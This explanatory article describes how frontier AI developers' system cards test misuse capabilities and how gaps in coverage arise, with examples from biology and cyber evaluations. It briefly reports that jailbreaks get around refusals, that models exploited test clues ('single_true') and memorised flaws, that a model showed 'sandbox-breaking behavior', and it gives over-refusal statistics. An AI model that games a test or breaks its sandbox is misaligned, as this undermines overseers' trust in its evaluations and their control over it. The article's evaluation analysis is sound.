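# What frontier AI system cards assess, and how missing misuse capabilities are found

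## What a system card is, and how a misuse capability can be missing from it

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, which safety tests the developer ran and what safeguards are in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such reports, though Google splits the material between a short "model card" and a much longer safety report. These reports are usually the main public record of pre-release testing.

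Much of the checking concerns misuse capabilities, which are model abilities that a person could use to harm others, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Nobody has a complete list of these. Users have found, for example, that general-purpose chatbots can work out where a photo was taken or who wrote an anonymous text. To interpret a card that omits such an ability, a reader needs to know how developers came to write these reports and what kinds of tests go into them.

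### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, introduced the form. Its nine authors, eight of them at Google, proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each machine-learning model they release. Their template has nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. They wanted results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, because an overall score can hide failures. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered these failures only once the systems were in use. The template also includes space for uses the developer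 advises against, modelled on warning labels for food and toys. The researchers were mainly worried about models that work badly, and worse for some people than for others.

A model can also be a concern because it does harmful tasks well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a system card. OpenAI had asked more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to attack the model and see what it would produce, and it used their findings in training GPT-4 to decline certain requests.

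The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) uses "system card" more strictly, for a disclosure about a whole product, meaning the model together with its filters, tools and other parts. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 newsletter post from the AI Research Center (TAIRC), points out that companies follow no single standard, so one card may describe an application built from several models, while another may describe a model family and the decision to release it.

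System cards have become much longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's card of June 2026 at 319 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is over 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from weapons risks to the model's possible welfare. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*). Coverage varies between companies. Mowshowitz, who reads nearly all of these documents, writes that an OpenAI card lacks a lot of what Anthropic includes (thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*).

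### The safety framework behind the card

What goes into a system card depends heavily on the developer's safety framework, a standing policy that names the severe risks the developer tests for and the capability levels that trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework covers successive models, and in each card the company applies it to one release.

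For example, when OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models, its Preparedness Framework had three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff tested the models in each category, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. The system card reported that neither model had reached the "High" threshold in any category (OpenAI, 2025). The framework would have called for stronger safeguards if either model had reached it.

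Thresholds can be hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. No single score is enough to determine this. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has reached this threshold, and it treats its recent models as though they have. It also publishes separate risk reports, which cover all its models together and come out on their own schedule, so a reader who looks only at the system card may miss part of the argument.

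Developers use experts, long trials and outside testers mostly for the risks named in the framework. The framework sets no threshold for capabilities outside those categories. Developers do test for other kinds of harm, but often with a different kind of test.

### Ability and refusal

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, whether or not it would normally refuse. A refusal test checks whether the released model declines requests that break the developer's rules. The two tests can give very different impressions of the same model.

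Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests and it declines 98, so it scores 98 percent on a refusal test. The tester then sends the same requests to a copy without the training to refuse, and the copy carries out every one correctly, scoring 100 percent on a capability test. Both scores are accurate, but nobody could have worked out the second from the first. Conversely, a weak model might agree to all 100 requests and carry out none correctly.

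The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a case in which an expert asked how to synthesize a dangerous chemical at home from simple ingredients. An early version of GPT-4 gave the steps, which OpenAI redacted, and the version of March 14, 2023 apologized and declined. OpenAI reasonably counted this as an improvement, but the refusal is poor evidence that the model had lost the knowledge. OpenAI also warned that users could still get forbidden content with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

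Refusal scores can also change when the model stays the same. Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, with no added instructions, the model gave harmless responses 94.67 percent of the time. On the consumer website, where Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation, the figure was 99.53 percent. Those instructions changed the model's behavior but not its underlying ability. Anthropic also offers one model with two sets of safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents Fable as the version for everyone and Mythos as the same underlying model for organizations that apply for access in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

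Refusals can also distort capability tests, because a model that declines a question looks as if it could not answer it. Anthropic dealt with this in several of its biology tests by using an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which had no safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead counts each refusal as a success in its biological and chemical tests. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems, fails 10 and refuses 30, its raw score is 60 and its adjusted score is 90, with the true figure somewhere between. This method avoids understating the danger but can overstate the model's skill. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in score to its safety training, so they are not good evidence of new skill in biology.

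Even a model that refuses nothing may show less than it can do. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools and reasoning time, to bring out a model's full ability. If elicitation is weak, a low score is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as a yardstick. The code requires elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage, and its examples include extra computing time, further training and software that lets the model work through a task in steps. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on what the model might do, since better prompting or longer runs could bring out more. The "upper bound" it gets from counting refusals as successes is compatible with this, because 90 is the most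 the model could have scored only in the setup tested.

### Five ways a capability can be missing

A coverage gap is a misuse-relevant capability for which a release's documents report no test. The gap is easy to overlook when the documents include a related test, either of refusals or of another version of the model.

The simplest case is a model whose card is missing or late. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a card, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) contrasted this with the company's public promises, including one made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. When the card came, weeks after the release, Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". By then Google had also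 announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no report yet either, according to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025). During such a delay, people are already using the model without a card that describes any of its risks.

A developer may also publish a full card without ever having considered the category. The card then looks complete, but it has no heading or result for the capability and no explanation of why it is missing. This happens easily with abilities that arise from a combination of ordinary features. In its summary of the o3 card, OpenAI writes that the model can crop and transform images and search the web while it reasons. Users soon used those tools to find where photos were taken. None of the three tracked categories would have prompted a test of that ability, but the list of categories doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had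 thought of it.

For some capabilities, the developer tested only refusals. This gap is easy to miss because the card still has a section on the subject, with a table and usually a high percentage, but the percentage counts safe or appropriate responses. For images, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra forbidden requests that combine text and pictures and measured how often the response was safe. The result shows how the model responds to such requests, but not how much it could extract from a picture if it complied. Anthropic likewise reports an "appropriate response rate" for long conversations about tracking and surveillance, which doesn't measure how well the model could track someone. Labels such as "harmless response rate" and "safe completion" indicate a refusal test.

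A fourth possibility is that the developer ran a capability test and withheld the result. The card may give a verdict without a number. In the Gemini 4 model card, Google reports that its red-team results (from testers who play the attacker) "satisfied required launch thresholds", which Mowshowitz found less than reassuring. Without the thresholds or the scores, an outsider cannot tell an easy pass from a narrow one. The card may also leave out the test entirely, as if the category had never come up. Companies sometimes have good reason to withhold details, since a precise account of a dangerous ability could help someone use it. TAIRC suggests that they name the category of information withheld, give the reason and state who can review it.

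The last kind of gap occurs when the tested model differs from the one people use, in either its version or its settings. The card reports a proper result but mentions the mismatch in a methods paragraph or a footnote. Mowshowitz notes in another review (thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. METR's findings may therefore overstate the released model's abilities. In the *GPT-5.5* card, OpenAI treats that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power for each answer. The extra computing power could well make Pro more capable, and OpenAI does test it separately where it thinks the difference matters. Different versions can also share a name. After the August update that OpenAI describes in *GPT-5.6* (2026), people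 in ChatGPT's ordinary chat and people in its coding tool were using different versions of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers could close much of this last gap by fully describing their test conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend that every evaluation report state what access testers had, including whether safeguards were on, and how much time and computing power they could use. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, which averaged 0.35 out of 2 on this point.

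### What silence in a card means

A developer may have run tests that it has not reported in a system card. While Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no card, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been through pre-release testing. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that when the lawmakers later made that accusation over the delay, the company answered that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the testers. If the company's account is right, it would have been wrong to infer from the missing card that the model was untested. But such general assurances are weak evidence that Google tested for any particular capability. According to TAIRC, NTIA has noticed the same problem across the industry, where disclosures vary so much that readers must work out for themselves whether missing information is truly unknown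 or was left out.

Developers can also leave tests out of system cards deliberately. Anthropic plans to stop using a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that a good score indicates a working virus. It may also skip its most laborious studies for a model that is no more capable than its predecessors. A reader who sees only the next card might mistake either omission for an oversight.

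A patient reader can check that the published documents contain no test of a capability. Showing that the company never tested it requires other evidence, such as a statement from the developer, internal records or the word of someone who had access to those records.

Even the checkable claim needs a date, because companies revise cards after release. OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra card on three days in September 2026, correcting some health scores and adding appendices on other products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists changes from June 11, two days after its release.

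## How developers test for weapons, hacking and autonomy risks

The severe risks in the largest companies' safety frameworks are mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Developers run their longest and most expensive tests on these risks and reach a formal verdict on each before releasing a model.

### How a risk gets onto the list

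Developers usually start from a disaster and work back to the abilities a model would need to help cause it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff use internal lists of risks, in-house experts and outside research to identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. They then define a critical capability level, the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but may not be severe. Google says it keeps checking whether the framework should cover other kinds of risk.

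OpenAI's conditions are more specific, and version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, lists five. OpenAI must see a plausible route from the capability to severe harm, and it must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be "net new", meaning people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

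Meta's threshold is whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could end in a catastrophic outcome, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks. In one of Meta's scenarios, small groups of people with low or moderate skill can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures.

Anthropic's thresholds also concern catastrophic harm. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing new biological and chemical weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) puts special emphasis on biological weapons, on the grounds that they probably have the greatest potential for harm and that AI may make them much easier to develop.

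The resulting lists overlap heavily. The table below gives each company's categories and, where there is one, its verdict on a release. The companies' verdicts on Claude Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are as quoted or reported in Mowshowitz's reviews of the Mythos card and the Gemini safety report. The Meta row follows METR's December 2025 description of the company's framework.

| Developer and release | Weapons | Hacking | AI research and loss of control | Manipulation |
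|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical: treated as High | Critical | AI self-improvement: below High | Not listed |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Chemical and biological: below CB-2, the higher threshold | Below Tier 2 | Automated AI research: below threshold; misalignment: low risk | Not listed |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Biological: may be approaching the critical level | May be approaching the critical level | AI research: assessed; stealth: may be approaching the tracked level | Listed, with an exploratory level |
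| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Similar to other leading models; filters added | No substantial increase in risk | Tests of deception and other behavior | No significant risk |
| Meta, framework only | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | Not listed | Not listed |

Each company defines its own levels, so these verdicts do not rank the models by danger. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. Google is more tentative, saying it "cannot rule out" that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the levels shown. It added safeguards in response.

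### Whether privacy inference would qualify

None of the five companies lists privacy inference, which means working out undisclosed facts about a person from text or images. It is also missing from METR's summary of the risks in all twelve frameworks.

Privacy inference would meet some of OpenAI's conditions. Testers can measure it by giving a model texts with known authors or photos with known locations and counting the correct answers. The harm can also be impossible to remedy, because a name and address can't be made private again once strangers know them. It is less clear whether the risk is net new, since skilled investigators could already identify some anonymous writers and locate some photos in 2021. But OpenAI's condition considers scale and cost, so a model that does in minutes what used to take an investigator days could plausibly meet it.

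Severity is the main obstacle to inclusion. A stalker who finds a victim's home might kill that person, but OpenAI's definition requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or enormous financial losses. The strongest case for inclusion is probably a government that uses a model to unmask thousands of anonymous critics, though OpenAI could answer that such a government already has police, informers and phone records. Someone could also add up many smaller harms, such as blackmail, harassment and lost jobs, to reach the threshold. That argument has some force, but the sum would be hard to estimate, and the condition about immediate or irreparable harm seems to fit one large disaster better than a slow accumulation.

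Google's tracked capability levels seem an easier place to include the ability to find people, because they cover harm below the severe level and Google says it may define them for additional risks. Immature research wouldn't rule this out, since Google already lists harmful manipulation while describing research on it as "nascent". A threat model in which a stalker or a hostile government uses Gemini to find people could plausibly count as significant harm, although Google gives no figure for how much harm is significant.

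Privacy inference would probably fail Meta's test on two counts, because people can do it without AI and because its usual harms are not catastrophic. Anthropic's focus on catastrophic harm would exclude it too. One of xAI's two reasons for emphasizing biology may apply to privacy inference, since a model could make it much easier to track someone down, but the other does not, since each case harms few people.

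Under the current criteria, privacy inference would probably not become a severe-risk category anywhere except perhaps at Google, and there only in the lower tier. This follows from the criteria the companies chose, and some chose differently. METR notes that the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere do not focus solely on catastrophes. NVIDIA's list includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation.

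A developer can also test a capability without making it a risk category in its framework. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports how effectively a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Influence campaigns are not among the risks METR lists for Anthropic's framework, so Anthropic could presumably run a similar test for privacy inference without changing the framework.

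### A biology exercise from start to finish

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how a developer gets from a feared disaster to a release decision. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It already treats its recent models as having reached the lower one, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons. The open question was whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, meaning that it could functionally replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

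The threat model is therefore a group that has some resources but lacks the right experts. Anthropic used substitute problems that call for similar research skills, because it cannot ask people to design a weapon. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths (a group of metals), with 16 participants in each. Participants used the model to research the problem and submitted written reports, which graders scored on feasibility and other qualities. Mowshowitz quotes the main results.

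Elicitation in an exercise like this depends partly on the participants, because someone who knows the subject can spot a bad answer and push the model towards a better one. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score, which is weak evidence that human expertise still made a difference. Teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic links to particular product interfaces and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. With fewer of these problems, a team might have gotten better results from the model.

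The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. If the teams used all 16 hours, or two ordinary working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model saved them about 13 working days.

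That is a lot of time, but both figures are participants' judgments of how they would have managed without the model, which is hard to know after spending 16 hours working with it. A second group attempting the same task without the model would give a direct measurement of uplift, though the result would depend on what tools that group could use. OpenAI's framework compares a novice using its model with one who has the tools of 2021, while Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Someone who can already use an older chatbot would presumably gain less from a new model than either baseline implies.

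The time saved is also weak evidence that the plans would work. No report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The plans would probably fail, which makes the 13 days saved much less valuable than they seem. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated how new its ideas were, and misjudged which technical details mattered. Catching such mistakes is much of an expert's role, so a group without experts might miss them.

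Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, and it had used similar reasoning for its previous models. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, and it found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses behind that judgment.

The release decision was based on that verdict and the CB-1 abilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable 5.2, the public version, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.2, the version for approved organizations, has looser safeguards.

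Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what higher number would have changed it. The estimate of working days nearly doubled in seven weeks. If it doubled again while feasibility stayed at 3, readers could not tell from the published reasoning whether the model would cross the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of exercise would warn of a sudden jump, for instance if someone found a way around the model's usual mistakes.

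### Biology thresholds with numbers

In biology, OpenAI's High threshold concerns whether a model can meaningfully help novices create a known threat. OpenAI suspects that one of the main things stopping novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists gain from doing experiments and rarely write down. It therefore ran four troubleshooting tests on GPT-6 Astra and compared each score with a numerical threshold drawn from human experts.

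| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

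OpenAI set each threshold at about the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, except on the tacit knowledge test. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but would have passed only two without credit for refusals. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI thinks the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate strong models. It may retire both, which would leave one pass and one fail.

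Developers can use the same test but compare the scores with different human baselines. xAI gave Grok 4.20 the same virology test and reported a score of 54 percent, close to Astra's. xAI's human baseline of 22 percent is the experts' average, while OpenAI's 31 percent represents an unusually good expert. Both models beat both baselines, but a weaker model could score between them. xAI warns that such baselines probably understate what people with experience in the exact subject can do. xAI also mistakenly says that Grok did worse than humans on both interpreting scientific figures and working through gene-cloning problems. In its own table, Grok beat the human baseline on cloning by 67 percent to 60.

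OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology concerns much rarer abilities, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI currently uses four tests for it, all substitutes for the real task. In one, from the company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives 5,000 variants of a virus shell, each labeled with how well it packages genetic material, and predicts the results for 1,100 more. The score measures how closely the model's ranking matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. Astra scored 0.528, above the 0.288 of a simple baseline using a freely available protein model but below the threshold of 0.600.

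Astra also scored below the thresholds on the three other tests, which use unpublished laboratory data so that a model can't simply recall the answers. OpenAI writes that it is hard to know where to set these thresholds. It chose provisional ones after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one test it also considered how well past mutation patterns predicted the results. Numerical thresholds make the decision easier to check, but choosing them still took a good deal of judgment.

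A test can also contain clues to its answers. In one that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to pick the proteins that would bind to a target from sets of five candidates, without being told how many would bind. Staff who read the transcripts found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". Astra itself scored zero, so the leak did not inflate its result, but staff would have missed the problem if they had looked only at the scores.

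### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology because a tester can let the model attack real software on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works. The tests usually measure how well the model can either find a flaw or write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's makers did not intend.

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures how well a model finds known software flaws. A CVE is an entry in a public catalog of these flaws. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 percent. With so many flaws in the test, chance is unlikely to explain the difference of about 150.

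The test is weaker evidence of how well a model finds flaws that nobody has reported yet. A model may have read about some published flaws during training, and recognizing one of those is easier than finding a new one. Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser is better evidence. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery results of Mythos 5.1 in scanning campaigns. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic on this, and the two campaigns may not have been a controlled comparison, but the bugs were in a real product that earlier Claude models had already searched.

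Exploitation looks harder. On ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a working exploit for a known flaw, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869, or 39 percent. Some of the tasks have no solution, so its success rate on the solvable ones is somewhat higher.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a narrower exploit test with 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable code, the fix and a short description, and makes five attempts. The grading software checks for 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the last stage in any attempt gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the number of stages it reached across all five attempts, divided by 16. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws.

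Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort, but OpenAI was cautious about interpreting the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the program. The exploit was real and the grading counted it as a success, but it relied partly on memory.

To keep Astra from relying on memorized flaws, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra gained full control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have memorized them.

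Expert testers then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that let it run commands on the computer once someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The published examples cover a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, and whether these count as "many" systems is a matter of judgment. OpenAI could have argued that it needed more examples, so the loose wording seems to have led to a stricter verdict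 in this case.

A Critical verdict meant that OpenAI needed safeguards during development as well as afterwards. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened those safeguards. It then released the model with closer monitoring, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

Anthropic, by contrast, says Mythos 5.2 has not reached Tier 2, which requires complete, autonomous cyber operations that include developing new offensive capabilities. Mowshowitz again asks which result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Both companies may be right, because a model can meet OpenAI's threshold by exploiting new flaws alone, while Anthropic's describes an entire operation. Readers who see only the labels could wrongly conclude that Astra is much better at hacking than Mythos 5.2.

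xAI's reasoning on hacking is much shorter. Grok 4.20 solved 53 percent of the challenges in CyBench, a public set of hacking exercises, without guidance. xAI decided that the model did not substantially increase risk because this score was not beyond what other leading models could do. Google's framework also allows the company to consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. There is some sense in this, because an attacker who already has an equally capable model gains little from another. But if every developer reasons this way, the standard rises with the field, and a company could release a dangerous model simply because a competitor had done so first.

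### How firm the thresholds are

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions on these thresholds as "ultimately a function of vibes". Staff gather a lot of data, see that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and decide whether the improvement is enough. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, at Anthropic and at the other large developers. The Gemini 4 review raises the concern that this approach works only while the people in charge care about the purpose of the rules.

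The companies acknowledge part of this. Google writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. Anthropic holds that no single score can settle whether a model has reached its weapons threshold. This is reasonable, because a fixed cutoff can be too high or too low, and OpenAI's tests show how quickly a good benchmark can become too easy. But without committing to a single score, a developer could still publish examples of results that would count as crossing the threshold.

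Developers can also change their thresholds, so this year's verdict may not be based on the same threshold as last year's. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn staff when a model may soon reach one. When a model sets off an alert, Google investigates, and it may adjust the alert threshold if it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to two thresholds, one for new biological and chemical weapons and one for automated AI research.

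The threshold for AI research has caused the sharpest dispute. The concern is that AI could speed up AI development so much that safety work and public oversight fall behind. Google sets its first critical level in this area at a substantial acceleration from historical rates but gives no figure. Anthropic sets its threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI, and that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its research staff.

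When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic again said it did not believe that the model's internal use had doubled the pace. Mowshowitz objects that the evidence did not support a confident statement. The central estimate was that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 recalculations gave a factor of 2 or more. METR's outside estimate was about 1.9, but it was for a later, unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic's belief was defensible because the central estimate was below 2, but these numbers should have given a reader serious doubts about it.

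During training, Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.2's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. It reported that the model was roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those skills. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic did this to stay below the threshold. Even if so, limiting a dangerous ability is one of the things a threshold should encourage.

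The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold for AI research. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the specified acceleration, and the company said it had relied on what it expected from future models. This is compatible with the card, which dealt with the effect of current models. But someone who read only the card would have thought Anthropic was still below its threshold.

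## How system cards handle privacy and other everyday misuse

Developers also test for misuse far short of catastrophe, such as fraud, harassment, surveillance, influence campaigns and the exposure of personal data. These tests usually have their own section of the system card, and most are refusal tests. Developers that cover privacy normally do so in that section.

### What the everyday misuse sections contain

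The safeguards chapter in one Anthropic system card begins with single requests, some that break Anthropic's rules and some that are harmless. It then covers requests with an ambiguous purpose, long conversations, child safety and bias. A later chapter covers agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, and includes tests of malicious coding and malicious computer use. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 puts influence campaigns under agents, judging by the section numbers in Mowshowitz's review of it.

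OpenAI ran separate tests of GPT-6 Astra for ordinary chats, images, users under 18 and agents. In the agent tests it graded the model's actions as well as its final answer. OpenAI reports that Astra handles requests for help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

xAI fits its main misuse results for Grok 4.20 into one small table. They include AgentHarm, a public test in which the model receives plainly malicious tasks, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment.

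Influence operations are a partial exception to the reliance on refusal tests, because Anthropic and xAI both tried to measure the ability itself. Anthropic's simulated influence campaign measured what a model with reduced safety training could do. xAI used MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns without saying it first. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against an older Grok model, and xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. The game is cheap to run and easy to score, but tricking a chatbot into saying a word is very different from changing a voter's mind, so a low score is only weak reassurance.

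### How a refusal test works

A refusal test starts with a set of requests that break the developer's rules. For Grok 4.20, xAI used several thousand, each a single message in one of six languages. A second model, the grader, classified each reply as help or a refusal. The violation rate is the share of requests that the model helped with. Some developers report the share of safe replies instead, so a higher number is better.

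Grok's violation rate on these prompts was 0.00. When xAI added jailbreaks to the user's message, the rate rose to 0.01, or 0.02 in the mode where several agents work together.

The same model did much worse on other prompts. Its violation rate on AgentHarm was 0.30, without any jailbreaks. xAI also ran an automated audit, in which a program invents detailed scenarios that push the model towards bad behavior. In that audit, the violation rate for cooperating with misuse was 0.14 in chats and 0.18 in agent tasks. It reached 0.32 when the standing instructions encouraged misuse, double the figure for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the new model being better at following standing instructions, which is usually desirable. Someone who saw only the first row of results would wrongly conclude that Grok 4.20 almost never helps with anything harmful.

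OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) also shows how much scores depend on the prompts. Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that browses the web for many steps and then writes a report with citations. It scored 0.97 for avoiding unsafe replies on OpenAI's standard prompts, 0.89 on a harder set and 0.50 on the most difficult conversations from an earlier round of attacks. Testers had designed those conversations to get unsafe replies from a different model, o3-mini, which scored 0.24 on them. None of these scores estimates how often the tool gives unsafe replies in ordinary use, and OpenAI gives the same warning about the deliberately difficult prompts it used for Astra.

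The choice of grader can also change which model looks safer. OpenAI asked human testers to compare pairs of answers to requests for risky advice, such as help planning an attack. They judged o3-mini safer than deep research about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI then turned the conversations into an automated test, and deep research scored higher, 0.67 to 0.61. These results don't quite contradict each other, because the human preference was slight and a ranking can separate two answers that would both fail a pass-or-fail test. But a reader who saw only the automated scores would wrongly conclude that people found deep research safer.

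A model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero, so developers also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model declines harmless requests that touch on a sensitive subject. OpenAI's example is a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies slightly more often than deep research did (0.98 versus 0.97), but it wrongly refused 29 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 14 percent for deep research. xAI says that it trains Grok to avoid over-refusing, but the Grok 4.20 card gives no over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests also refuses many harmless ones.

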